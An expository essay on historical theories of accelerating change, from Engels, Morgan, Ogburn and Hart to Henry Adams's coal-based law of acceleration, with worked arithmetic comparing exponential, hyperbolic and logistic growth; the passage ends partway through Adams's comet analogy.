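# Laws of accelerating historical change, from Henry Adams to Vernor Vinge

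## What it means to say that change accelerates

A law of acceleration is a claim that the rate of historical change rises in a regular pattern. Since the nineteenth century, writers have proposed such laws for inventions, scientific knowledge, world population and thought itself. Some meant only steady compounding, while others drew a curve and used it to predict the date on which the process would have to end.

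Two of those dates have recently passed. The American historian Henry Adams, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), calculated that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921, or in about 2025 if one of his eras lasted a century longer than he supposed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a formula to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population that autumn was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

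These two failed forecasts matter because the mistake behind them is common. People see that change is accelerating and conclude that it is heading toward a discontinuity, after which earlier trends and rules no longer apply. But change can accelerate forever without reaching a discontinuity. Whether it reaches one depends on how it accelerates, which takes some arithmetic to work out.

### Rate, acceleration and law

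Change accelerates when its rate rises. In a town of 1,000 people, for example, the population's rate of change is the number of people the town gains each year. If the town gains 100 people every year, its population grows, but the growth does not accelerate. The growth accelerates if the town gains 100 people in the first year, 101 in the second and 102 in the third.

The accelerating town adds more people each year, but its percentage growth rate falls. In its first year it grows by 10 percent. In its fiftieth year it gains 149 people, but it already has about 7,100, so it grows by only 2.1 percent. Two people could use the same figures to argue, both correctly, that growth is speeding up and that it is slowing down. Much of the argument about accelerating history has this form.

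A percentage growth rate can also be expressed as a doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) gives a rule of thumb for estimating it in years, which is to divide 70 by the annual percentage. A quantity growing 5 percent a year doubles in about 14 years, and one growing 7 percent doubles in about ten. The doubling time stays constant as long as the percentage does, and shortens if the percentage rises.

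None of this yet amounts to a law. A column of past headcounts only describes what happened, however smooth it looks. The philosopher Karl Popper illustrated the difference with a snapped thread, in a passage that Farnam Street reproduces. Explaining why the thread snapped requires a universal hypothesis (any thread of this structure breaks under more than one pound) and some particular facts (this thread had that structure, and someone hung two pounds on it). The hypothesis also covers threads that nobody has loaded yet. A trend can't be extended to new cases in this way, because it depends on conditions that change.

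Besides a rising line, then, a law of acceleration needs a quantity that other people can measure, a rule that ties its growth to some cause, and a statement of when the rule holds, so that a later count could prove the law wrong. Compound interest meets this standard. The bank pays interest in proportion to the balance, so the balance grows exponentially for as long as the bank keeps paying. Bartlett calculates that one dollar at 5 percent, compounded continuously, becomes 72 billion dollars in 500 years. The arithmetic is correct, but a bank is unlikely to keep paying for that long.

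### Three curves

The curve a quantity follows depends on whether its percentage growth rate stays the same, rises or falls as the quantity gets bigger. Von Foerster and colleagues describe all three cases for a population, starting with the simplest, in which births minus deaths per head stays constant.

That case gives exponential growth, which is growth with a constant doubling time. If X is the quantity and g its fixed percentage rate, written as a fraction, then

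dX/dt = gX, and so X(t) = X₀ · 2^(t/T),

where X₀ is the starting amount and T, the doubling time, equals 0.693/g. With a doubling every ten years, the quantity is 1,024 times its starting size after a century and about a million times after two. After a thousand years the multiple has 31 digits. It is still a finite number, and it will be finite on every later date too.

Now let the percentage rate rise with the quantity. In the simplest version it rises in proportion, so that dX/dt = gX². Each time X doubles, its percentage rate doubles as well, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 10 years, the second takes 5, the third 2.5, and the total is

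10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 20 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into those 20 years. After ten of them the quantity has grown 1,024-fold, as the exponential did in a century, and about a week remains. After twenty it has grown about a millionfold and ten minutes remain. In this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, the doubling time shrinks toward zero fast enough for the formula to reach infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Von Foerster and colleagues noted that the doubling time on their curve is proportional to the time left, while on an exponential it is constant. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that their formula implied a population doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

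Growth also reaches infinity in a finite time if each doubling takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, but the series 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ... adds up to 100 years instead of 20. Shrinking intervals alone are not enough, though. If the doublings take 10 years, then 10/2, then 10/3, then 10/4, and so on, the intervals also shrink toward zero, but their sum has no upper limit. A thousand doublings take about 75 years and a million take about 144. Doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, behaves in roughly this way. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton CITP, notes that a literal infinity requires growth faster than any exponential. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, since doubly exponential growth is also faster than any exponential, yet remains finite at every date.

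One formula covers most of these cases. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, writes it as

dX/dt = gX^φ,

and everything turns on the exponent φ. At φ = 1 the growth is exponential. Anywhere above 1 it reaches infinity in finite time. Between 0 and 1 the quantity behaves like the town, with ever larger yearly gains and an ever smaller percentage. All of these are "accelerating" in the loose sense. The borderline is also thin. With φ at 1.1 and a first doubling of ten years, infinity comes after about 149 years, but the first three doublings take 10, 9.3 and 8.7 years, and it would take good historical data to tell those from 10, 10 and 10.

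Some growth theorists dismiss formulas that end in infinity. Sandberg quotes two who reject values of φ above 1 outright because, they argue, infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He objects that they demand too much of a model. A model may describe growth well for centuries and then fail near its singular date because something it left out takes over. On this view, the infinity marks the latest point by which the rule must have stopped working. The formula cannot predict whether a collapse, a plateau or some new kind of growth comes afterwards.

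In the third case the percentage rate falls as the quantity grows, because room or food runs short. The result is logistic growth, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Von Foerster and colleagues cite fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes as populations that roughly follow it. The physicist and forecaster Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, puts the rule in words: growth is proportional both to what the process has already achieved and to what remains. In symbols,

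X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, α sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint, at which growth is fastest. Up to the midpoint the yearly gains rise, so the logistic curve accelerates as well, for half its life.

Early data from a logistic process do not reveal its ceiling, because the curve at first resembles an exponential. Modis measured how long the resemblance lasts. When the process has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 percent higher; at the halfway mark it is twice as high. In his example of cumulative American oil production, an exponential fitted the figures from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did, and the two diverged only afterwards.

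All three curves in the table start at 1 and double in the first ten years (very nearly, for the logistic, which has a ceiling of 1,024).

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 4 | infinite | 4.0 |
| 50 | 32 | – | 31 |
| 70 | 128 | – | 114 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 512 |
| 150 | 32,768 | – | 993 |

### Why an exponential singles out no date

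An exponential curve has no "knee" where its climb begins, though many people have looked for one. On ordinary graph paper, the curve looks nearly flat at first and then steep. Modis, a critic of runaway forecasts, notes that the apparent bend moves to a later date if the vertical axis covers a larger range of values and to an earlier one if it covers a smaller range. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the curve is a straight line.

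Bartlett makes the same point with the old story of the chessboard, on which a king must place one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Each square takes one grain more than all the earlier squares combined, so the fourth takes 8 while the first three hold 7. If a country's use of electricity grows by 7 percent a year, it doubles about every ten years, and the country will consume roughly as much in the next decade as in its entire history up to now.

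If a quantity grows exponentially and more than doubles every ten years, it grows more in each decade than in all earlier time, for as long as the growth lasts. A grandmother and her grandson could each say this of the last ten years, decades apart, and both would be right. The observation therefore doesn't show that a decade is exceptional or where it falls on the curve.

The writer Kevin Kelly used this against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a technological singularity for around the 2040s. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly argued that an exponential appears to shoot upward wherever the chart stops, so someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have placed the singularity in 1800. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that he had never meant a point of infinity. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of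 a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside. This clarification is fair, but if the singularity is a limit on foresight, the steepness of the curve cannot establish it. The case has to rest on what whatever is growing will be able to do.

Kelly's argument works only against exponentials. Two people who live a century apart on the same hyperbolic curve, and who know its formula, will calculate the same end date. So it matters greatly which of the curves, if any, history has followed.

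An exponential curve can still have a special date, but only because of a limit or threshold outside the curve. Bartlett imagines bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. The bottle is still 97 percent empty at 11:55 and half full at 11:59. Noon is special only because of the bottle's size, and a bottle twice as large would fill at 12:01. A threshold works the same way. If machines improve exponentially and human ability stays constant, the two curves cross on a particular date, though the machines' curve has no kink there.

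### The positions

Writers who have said that change accelerates have meant different things by it. Friedrich Engels, the anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan and the sociologists William Ogburn and Hornell Hart held that knowledge compounds because each generation builds on what it inherits. Ogburn added that institutions adjust late, a delay he named cultural lag. Adams divided history into phases, eras in which thought keeps one form and direction, and made each far shorter than the last. Von Foerster and his students described growth that follows a true hyperbola. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, the biophysicist John Platt and the molecular biologist Gunther Stent saw rapid acceleration as a stage that would pass, like the steep middle of an S-curve. Alvin Toffler was more concerned with the distress that rapid change causes people, which he called future shock, than with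 the shape of the curve.

The last group linked acceleration to intelligence. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, had spoken of progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which in turn design still better ones. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the technological singularity its best-known definition, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence becomes the driver of progress. The term has since acquired other meanings. Sandberg lists nine in all, including progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which he says few people, if any, find plausible.

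## Knowledge that compounds: Engels, Morgan, Ogburn and Hart

In 1844 Friedrich Engels set out to refute Thomas Malthus in "Outlines of a Critique of Political Economy", an essay in the *Deutsch-Französische Jahrbücher*, a journal that Karl Marx co-edited in Paris. Malthus, an English economist, had argued that population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) while the produce of the land grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4), so population always presses against the food supply. Engels agreed that land is limited, but noted that the labour to work it grows with the population. He also argued that Malthus had forgotten science, which "advances in proportion to the knowledge bequeathed to it by the previous generation". Since population grows in proportion to the size of the previous generation, Engels concluded that science must grow geometrically too.

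This is compound interest with knowledge as the balance. Engels saw no end to it, since he thought the progress of science unlimited.

Engels's argument doesn't fully answer Malthus, because two quantities can both grow geometrically at very different rates, and Engels gave little evidence that science was growing faster than population. He named two chemists, Humphry Davy and Justus Liebig, whose work had improved farming. He also cited an estimate by the historian Archibald Alison that Britain could, within ten years, grow enough grain for six times its population. A population that doubled every 25 years, as Malthus thought an unchecked one would, would use up that margin in about 65 years. After that, knowledge would have to keep compounding, as Engels claimed it does, and farmers would have to keep turning more knowledge into more grain, which his principle doesn't cover.

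### Morgan's hundred thousand years

Lewis Henry Morgan applied the same principle to all of human existence. He divided it into savagery, barbarism and civilization, a ranking of peoples that anthropologists have since abandoned. In *Ancient Society* (1877), he compared the three periods by working backwards and crossing out inventions and institutions. He first removed the telegraph, the steam engine and printing, then the aqueduct and the alphabet, then iron, then bronze and herds of animals, until he arrived at people without fire or articulate speech.

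Morgan thought the earliest inventions had been the hardest, because their makers had "next to nothing to assist mental effort". He argued that each piece of knowledge helped people gain more, so human progress had been "in a ratio not rigorously but essentially geometrical". He assumed humans had existed for 100,000 years and assigned at least 60,000 of them to savagery, 35,000 to barbarism and about 5,000 to civilization.

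Morgan derived these figures from the law, so they are not independent evidence for it. He assumed geometrical progress, inferred that the early periods must have been long, and divided up the years to match. His independent evidence was that ancient remains form a graded series from crude work to fine, which establishes the order of development but is compatible with almost any speed.

He did notice an odd consequence of the law. Relative to what people already had, he suggested, savagery may have achieved more than barbarism, and barbarism more than civilization. The arithmetic supports him. If knowledge had doubled every 5,000 years, his period of savagery would contain twelve doublings, barbarism seven and civilization one. Civilization's one doubling would still have added as much knowledge as all earlier periods combined, but savagery would have multiplied its starting stock about 4,000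 times.

### Ogburn and the stock of inventions

Morgan said that knowledge leads to more knowledge, but he said little about how. The American sociologist William Ogburn supplied a mechanism in *Social Change, with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). He began his account of modern maladjustment by noting that culture was changing faster than ever, while climate, geology and human biology changed as slowly as they always had. If the human body and brain had hardly changed since the last ice age, better brains could not explain the speed-up, so he looked for the cause in culture itself.

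Ogburn began by arguing that know-how outlives objects. An axe wears out, but the next generation learns how to make another. Some knowledge does disappear. Ogburn mentioned reports that some Melanesian islanders had forgotten how to make canoes, and noted that hardly anyone still chipped flint for hunting. But people add more than they discard, a process he called selective accumulation. He thought this described tools and materials much better than customs or religion, where he saw little accumulation and perhaps some loss.

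Ogburn also argued that inventors mostly combine things that already exist. The telegraph combined existing batteries, coils, circuits and signalling codes. Once there were boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to build a steamboat. A modern printing press might depend on thousands of earlier achievements. Need alone would not produce any of these inventions. Parents in earlier ages wanted to keep their babies alive at least as badly as parents in 1922 did, but they lacked the medicine to do it. Ogburn therefore revised the proverb that necessity is the mother of invention, giving existing culture the larger role.

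If inventions draw on the existing stock and then add to it, a bigger stock should lead to more inventions, and change should accelerate. Nobody in the last ice age could have invented the streetcar, however clever they were. Ogburn found this pattern of acceleration in the prehistoric chronology accepted in his day, which gave about 25,000 years to each of the early changes in stone tools and about 10,000 to a later series of changes. He thought change in his own time should be measured in generations or even decades.

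As a second kind of evidence, Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at the calculus, John Couch Adams and Leverrier both predicted Neptune, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. So many coincidences suggest that the state of knowledge largely decides when an invention becomes possible, and that if one able person misses it, another will probably find it.

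### Possible combinations and actual inventions

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the stock. A stock of n elements has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten elements make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 40 make 780, so each doubling of the stock roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If inventors can combine any number of elements at once, 20 elements allow more than a million combinations and 40 allow about a trillion.

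If a fixed share of the possible pairs of existing inventions became new inventions each year, yearly inventions would grow with the square of the stock, and the stock would grow hyperbolically. Taken literally, then, the combination argument implies far faster growth than Ogburn claimed.

Most possible pairs are useless, however, like an umbrella joined to a plough. Somebody has to think of the useful ones, pay to test them and persuade other people to adopt the result. Suppose a workshop can test 30 pairs a year, and one in ten works. It will produce three inventions a year whether 190 or 780 pairs are waiting, so its stock will grow in a straight line.

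Steady compounding is a case in between. The table shows what it requires if new inventions each year equal 10 percent of the stock.

| Elements in stock | Possible pairs | New inventions a year | Possible pairs per new invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| 20 | 190 | 2 | 95 |
| 40 | 780 | 4 | 195 |

For its stock of inventions to grow exponentially, a society has to realize a shrinking share of the possible combinations, and that share has to fall at a particular rate. Growth is faster than exponential if the share falls more slowly, and the percentage growth rate declines if it falls more quickly. Counting combinations shows why a larger stock might help, but it doesn't show which curve to expect, because that depends on how many people are inventing, how well they choose what to try, and whether good combinations get harder to find.

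Ogburn called the resemblance to compound interest a standard "for purposes of comparison not description", and he listed ways in which it failed. Inventions, unlike dollars in a bank, differ in how many others they lead to. Steam power led to many, and the turbine to far fewer. He therefore expected growth in jumps, with a burst of change after each fundamental invention and then a calmer period, unless another fundamental invention arrived first. His example was the horse, which changed much of the Plains Indians' way of life after they adopted it from the Spaniards. He also named influences unrelated to the size of the stock of inventions, including contact with other peoples, population growth and religious hostility to new ideas.

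He made few firm claims about the future. He expected much more rapid change "if the past be a guide", but he warned that even a formula that fitted the record would describe only past experience. He considered several things that might slow growth, including a shortage of natural resources and a limit to how much culture a society can absorb. He doubted that people would run out of wants, pointing out that a writer two thousand years earlier could have looked at the houses, clothes and carts of the day and thought human needs fairly well met.

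### Cultural lag

Ogburn's best-known idea is cultural lag. The parts of a culture depend on one another, so a change in one part, such as an invention, requires changes in others, which often come late. The social psychologist Floyd Allport, in *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's book, thought this idea brilliant and picked out the family as an example. The move from farming to industry disrupted the family's old economic and social arrangements, and the trouble lasted until societies developed compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws to deal with it.

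Lag need not get worse as change accelerates, provided technology doubles at a constant rate. Suppose it doubles every 40 years and institutions always take 20 years to adjust. Institutions will then always suit a stock of technology about 71 percent as large as the current one. The number of overdue adjustments keeps rising, but their share of the total stays the same. The 71 percent would fall if institutions slowed down or if technology doubled faster, reaching 50 percent with a doubling time of 20 years. So a growing sense of being left behind could mean that technology is growing faster than exponentially, but it could also mean that people notice the number of unsolved problems more than the proportion.

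Ogburn worried about individuals as well as institutions. He wrote that children were outdistancing their parents and that people had barely begun to adjust to one change before the next set in. He asked whether it would take forty or fifty years of education to prepare someone for life if the social heritage kept growing. The likely alternative was specialization, in which each person learns a narrower part of the whole.

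### Objections to the evidence

Allport's main complaint was that Ogburn had made culture into a force of its own. He argued that people, not tools, invent things. He thought a party of New York engineers and mechanics left empty-handed in the Australian wilderness could build a creditable civilization within a few years, because they would carry the culture in their habits and skills. Ogburn's laws of growth and lag were close to the facts, in Allport's view, though they "do not explain social change, but merely describe it".

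The thought experiment weakens Ogburn's argument less than Allport supposed. Ogburn had also said that what accumulates is the knowledge of how to make things, and Allport allowed that Ogburn might accept the restatement. Allport's complaint about explanation is more serious. If growth depends on how many people can invent and how well they have learned, then the stock of inventions is only one of the conditions, and a law that mentions only the stock may fail when the others change. Allport's own alternative relied on inherited differences in intelligence between groups, and it has held up much less well than the point he used it to make.

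Allport also objected that Ogburn had printed no list of inventions made by only one person to set beside the list of 148, so readers could not tell whether duplication was the rule or the exception. Ogburn had already argued in his book that once an invention becomes widely known, nobody has any reason to invent it again, so a single inventor does not show that no one else could have done it. This is true, but if duplicates support inevitability and single inventions don't count against it, no list could ever be evidence against the thesis. Ogburn was more candid about the wheel. He thought people had probably invented it only once, and he admitted that logs and draught animals did not explain why it had appeared where it did.

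Another difficulty with counting inventions is that somebody has to decide which ones to include. Ogburn saw this before his critics did. He wanted a year-by-year record of inventions, but conceded that any partial list would overrepresent recent years because recent records are fuller. He instead used the number of patents the United States Patent Office had granted in each five-year period since 1840. Clerks had recorded these patents at the time, so the counts were not biased toward the present by what historians remembered.

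Patent counts only partly resolve the objection. The rules Ogburn quoted allowed patents for new machines, improvements to machines, and ornamental designs, and each patent counted equally in the total. The total can also rise because a country has more people, or because more firms find it worthwhile to apply for patents. Ogburn called the figures valuable but fragmentary, which seems right, since they are good evidence that Americans were patenting more but weaker evidence that knowledge was compounding.

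### Hart's measured curves

Hornell Hart, a sociologist at Duke University, took a different approach to the problem in the 1940s and 1950s. Much of his evidence measured what inventions could do instead of how many there were. His series included the fastest speeds at which people had travelled, the range of weapons and the area they could devastate, the efficiency of cutting tools, and life expectancy. A speed in miles per hour does not depend on anyone's opinion about which inventions were important. Hart still had to choose which abilities to plot, and a person looking for acceleration will more readily think of technologies that have improved quickly, such as aircraft, than of those that have changed little.

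Hart fitted growth curves to these series, chiefly the S-shaped logistic. This was a respectable method at the time, and the economist Spengler (1949) listed the logistic theory first in his survey of the field, *Theories of Socioeconomic Growth*. Hart found that a single technique tends to rise slowly, then quickly, and then flatten as it nears its limits. A new technique starts another surge from a higher level, as the railway did after the horse and the aeroplane after the railway. He concluded that over the long run, despite stagnation and setbacks, human power to achieve material purposes had grown at an accelerating rate. In a 1946 article on the atomic bomb, he drew a lesson close to Ogburn's, that knowledge of how to manage societies had to catch up with knowledge of how to destroy them.

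Hart's chain of surges explains how the best available performance can keep climbing even though every particular technology runs into limits. If each surge multiplies performance tenfold and takes a century, the overall trend is exponential. If each surge instead takes half as long as the one before, the trend is hyperbolic. The trend therefore depends on how soon each new technique arrives and how much it raises performance, and the previous technique's S-curve doesn't determine either.

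Some of the series also have limits that no new technique can raise. No point on Earth is more than about 20,000 kilometres from any other, so a weapon with that range can hit any target on the planet. A chart of useful range must level off there, even if engineers keep improving the missile.

### How the idea became a commonplace

By Hart's time the idea of accelerating invention had spread well beyond sociology, with some help from the American government, and officials and general readers could find it outside books of social theory. Ogburn directed research for President Hoover's Committee on Social Trends, which published the two-volume *Recent Social Trends* in 1933. According to *Innovation Without the Word* (2013), he then served as research director for a federal technological forecasting project that produced a report in 1937.

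The French historian Daniel Halévy gave the idea a lasting name in his *Essai sur l'accélération de l'histoire* of 1948. He drew on Jules Michelet, who had written in the 1870s that time had strangely doubled its pace. In one lifetime of 72 years, Michelet had seen two great revolutions that might once have come two thousand years apart. Halévy was writing soon after Hiroshima, for readers who had lived through two world wars and needed little persuading. But he described great events crowding together without proposing a quantity that others could measure, so a skeptic had no way to test whether two revolutions in one lifetime was a record.

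The British historian Arnold Toynbee also wrote of the quickening pace of technology, but he did not equate it with progress. In *A Study of History* he argued that techniques can improve while a civilization stagnates or breaks down. He looked for growth in a shift of effort from material problems to spiritual ones, and in a simplification of technique that he called etherialization. His objection applies to Ogburn and Hart only if they claimed that civilization as a whole was advancing. Ogburn, at least, had confined his claim about accumulation mostly to material things.

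In the United States, the popular historian Frederick Lewis Allen (1952) opened "Faster, Faster", a chapter of *The Big Change*, with Henry Adams's law of acceleration. Readers could take from the chapter the simple idea that the power at human disposal was growing faster and faster.

The designer Buckminster Fuller tried to support the commonplace with firmer evidence by charting the discovery of the chemical elements. Elements were a clever choice because they are well defined, chemists agree fairly closely on who found each one and when, and nobody can pad the list with minor improvements. Fuller also regarded the elements as the basic stock from which all other technology draws, so his chart showed Ogburn's mechanism at its source. The acceleration on it is real, with about 14 elements known in 1700, a little over 30 in 1800 and more than 80 in 1900.

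But there are only 92 elements up to uranium, the heaviest that occurs in nature in any quantity. About ten of them were still undiscovered at the start of the twentieth century, and chemists identified the last, promethium, in 1945. Since then, scientists have found new elements only by making them in laboratories, usually a few atoms at a time.

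## Henry Adams: a law of acceleration and a date for its end

Henry Adams (1838–1918) proposed the law that Frederick Lewis Allen retold in 1952. Unlike Ogburn, who counted inventions, Adams measured power. He was the grandson and great-grandson of American presidents, had taught medieval history at Harvard, and freely admitted that he lacked mathematics.

Adams left two texts on acceleration. "A Law of Acceleration (1904)", a chapter of his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams* (privately printed in 1907, published in 1918), describes a doubling but gives no date for its end. "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", a 1909 essay that his brother Brooks published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919), gives the year in which the acceleration ends.

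### Coal as a gauge of progress

Adams chose coal because he thought the nineteenth century had agreed to measure its own progress by it. He wrote that world output had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900 "in the form of utilized power". Adams estimated that improved engines got three or four times as much power from each ton in 1900 as in 1840, so the tonnage could double more slowly than the power.

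Modern statistics support Adams's claim if his estimate of the gain in power per ton of coal is right. According to Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000*, the world burned coal equivalent to 28 million tonnes of oil in 1840 and 480 million in 1900. That is a 17-fold increase, or a doubling every 14 or 15 years. Adams estimated that each ton also came to yield three or four times as much power, which would make the increase in usable power 51- to 69-fold, or a doubling about every ten years.

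North American coal use roughly doubled every ten years, from 11 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 1860 to 23 million in 1870, 45 million in 1880 and 89 million in 1890. An American who watched those decades had good reason to think that ten-year doubling was the natural pace of growth.

A constant doubling time, however, means only exponential growth, and world coal output falls slightly short of even that. The doubling times below come from the same figures, with no allowance for better engines.

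| Period | Growth in world coal use | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1820 | 1.7-fold | 26 years |
| 1820–1840 | 2.3-fold | 16 years |
| 1840–1860 | 2.9-fold | 13 years |
| 1860–1880 | 2.5-fold | 15 years |
| 1880–1900 | 2.3-fold | 16 years |
| 1900–1920 | 1.5-fold | 35 years |
| 1920–1940 | 1.3-fold | 60 years |

Coal use grew fastest, in percentage terms, when Adams was a young man. By the time he proposed his law, the percentage growth rate had been falling for forty years, although the yearly additions were larger than ever. This is the same confusion between percentage growth and yearly additions as in the example of the growing town.

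Adams also changes the starting year. In the 1918 edition, which reprints the private printing with his marginal corrections, the sentence about coal starts from 1840. A page later he assumes the ten-year doubling period as far back as 1820, and by the end of the chapter he is writing of a rate "since 1800" and of forces that had grown a thousand times or more. Doubling every ten years until 1900 gives a 64-fold increase from 1840 but a 1,024-fold increase from 1800, which is 16 times larger. Coal use grew about 69-fold between 1800 and 1900, so for the power from coal to grow a thousandfold, each ton would have had to yield about 15 times as much power at the end of the century as at the beginning.

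Adams said he could test the rate in a thousand ways, and he worked through the example of the ocean steamer. In 1905 a traveller could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean. Halving this every ten years gave him 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough. But he named no ship of 1835 for comparison, so his calculation assumes the rate without testing it. He had no ratio for temperatures and borrowed the ten-year one "for convenience".

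Coal has another weakness as a measure of civilization's total power. In 1840 it supplied about 6 percent of the energy people used, and firewood and other plant matter supplied nearly all the rest. Total energy use doubled only about every 45 years between 1840 and 1900, so some of coal's rise came from replacing these older fuels. Adams could reply that most of the wood was burned for cooking and heating, and that he cared about engines.

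Helen Thompson's *Is energy the god of progress?*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, argues that Adams was so taken with electricity as a cosmic symbol that he overlooked the shift from coal to oil in the world's navies. His friend the physicist Samuel Langley had also told him that the dynamo, the generator Adams made the emblem of the new century, conveyed the heat of coal from one place to another, but Adams passed over this too.

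### Why the mind would need to jump

Adams readily admitted that he had no output figures for the centuries before 1800. He said one could assume a doubling every fifty years or every twenty-five, since the period mattered little once people admitted the acceleration. He then suggested carrying the same rate back to 1400 "to save trouble". The choice of period matters more than he implied, because over four centuries a fifty-year doubling multiplies the starting quantity by 256, while a twenty-five-year doubling multiplies it by about 65,000.

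Adams also suggested a "formula of squares", in which the force of one century, multiplied by itself, gives the force of the next. If one century had a force of 2, the next four would have forces of 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This growth is doubly exponential, which is far faster than steady doubling but still finite at every date. Adams said that other formulas would do as well and that this one happened to be simple.

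Adams's explanation for the acceleration was odder than his arithmetic. He thought that the forces of nature attracted the human mind as the sun attracts a comet, and that each force people captured strengthened the pull. In his account, Newton watched an apple and Franklin flew a kite, and the forces came to them. "Man created nothing", he wrote of the scientific revolution. Ogburn would later attribute acceleration to the growing stock of inventions. Adams did suggest one measure of the attraction that others could have checked, the number of people pursuing new forces, which he put at a few scores or hundreds in 1838 and many thousands in 1905.

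At the end of the chapter, Adams argued that if complexity doubled every ten years, a person educated for one generation's world would be useless in the next. He thought the average mind had already given up by 1850. He expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power, and bombs to double in number and force each decade. Another generation at this pace would require "a new social mind". He wrote that the mind had coped with new forces for five or ten thousand years and that nothing yet proved it would fail, "but it would need to jump".

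Adams didn't say what thought would jump to. He listed several possibilities, depending on which physical process thought resembled. It might swing into a new equilibrium like a comet, burn up like a meteor, or reach its full size and stop growing like a vegetable. These endings have little in common, and the doubling of coal power is compatible with all of them.

Adams wrote in the next chapter that if his theory came anywhere near to measuring motion, it would "verify or disprove itself within thirty years". The law required usable power to double every ten years from 1900, an eightfold increase by 1930. World use of coal, oil, gas and primary electricity together had roughly doubled by then, so each unit of energy would have had to do nearly four times as much work. Better power stations and engines might have supplied part of that gain. By 1950, when Adams thought mathematicians should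 be able to plot humanity's future orbit, the law required a 32-fold increase. Energy use had grown about threefold, so efficiency would have had to improve about tenfold.

### What Adams took from Willard Gibbs

The 1909 essay begins with chemistry. Willard Gibbs, a mathematical physicist at Yale, published a long memoir on substances in equilibrium between 1876 and 1878. A phase, in his sense, is a physically distinct part of a system, such as the ice in a glass of iced water. His phase rule is

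F = C − P + 2,

where C is the number of independent chemical components, P is the number of phases present together, and F is the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that an experimenter can vary freely without losing a phase.

For pure water, C is 1. When only liquid water is present, F is 2, so temperature and pressure can vary independently. When water and steam are present together, F is 1, so setting the pressure also sets the boiling point. When ice, water and steam are all present, F is 0, so the three can coexist at only one temperature and pressure.

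The formula has no term for time, and nobody can use it to calculate how long water will remain water or which phase will come next. Adams knew that he was stretching it, and conceded that Gibbs's "Phase was not the Phase of History". He wanted the idea that a substance under changing conditions keeps its form up to some critical point and then changes suddenly. The term "critical point" was itself a poor fit, because in physics the critical point of water is the temperature and pressure beyond which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct, so that one can turn into the other without a sudden change. (In the 1907 printing of the *Education*, Adams had confused Gibbs with Wolcott Gibbs, a Harvard chemist. The later text of *Chapter XXXI* corrects the error.)

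Adams next replaced pressure with attraction and temperature with acceleration, but kept the name "volume". He arranged the phases of the universe in order of increasing thinness: solid, liquid, gas, electricity, the ether (the medium that physicists of the time thought carried light), space, and pure mathematical thought. He reasoned that if thought was a substance on this scale, it should have phases of its own.

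Adams credited the idea that thought passes through stages to the French statesman Turgot, writing about 1750, and the philosopher Auguste Comte, who taught from about 1830 that the mind had passed through theological, metaphysical and positive (scientific) stages. Adams kept the idea of stages but moved the boundaries between them. He wanted one change of direction that nobody disputed, and he found it between Saint Augustine and Francis Bacon. He argued that the Church itself had recognized the break when it condemned Galileo in 1633.

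Adams put everything before 1600 into a single Religious Phase. He saw the move from many gods to one as concentrating the old belief in hidden powers, which changed the speed of thought but not its direction. In the Mechanical Phase, from 1600 to 1900, people explained the world by matter and gravitation. Adams believed that an Electric Phase had just begun and that an Ethereal Phase would follow it.

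One argument in the essay does not depend on this chemistry. Adams imagined an ape of a hundred thousand years ago looking back over the history of instinct. It would have seen millions of years of success, in the eye, the wing and the populating of every continent. Asked how to do better, it would have wished to swim like a fish and soar like a bird, not to be a mathematician. On this view, those who live inside a phase can imagine only more of what they already value. The story makes a change of kind easier to believe in but does not indicate when one would happen.

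### The comet, and why Adams dropped it

In the *Education*, Adams had compared thought to the great comet of 1843, which fell almost straight toward the sun, swung round it and flew back the way it had come. In the essay he wrote that the comet began to bend from its line at five in the morning, passed closest to the sun at half past ten, moving at about 350 miles a second, and was on its way back into space by five in the afternoon.

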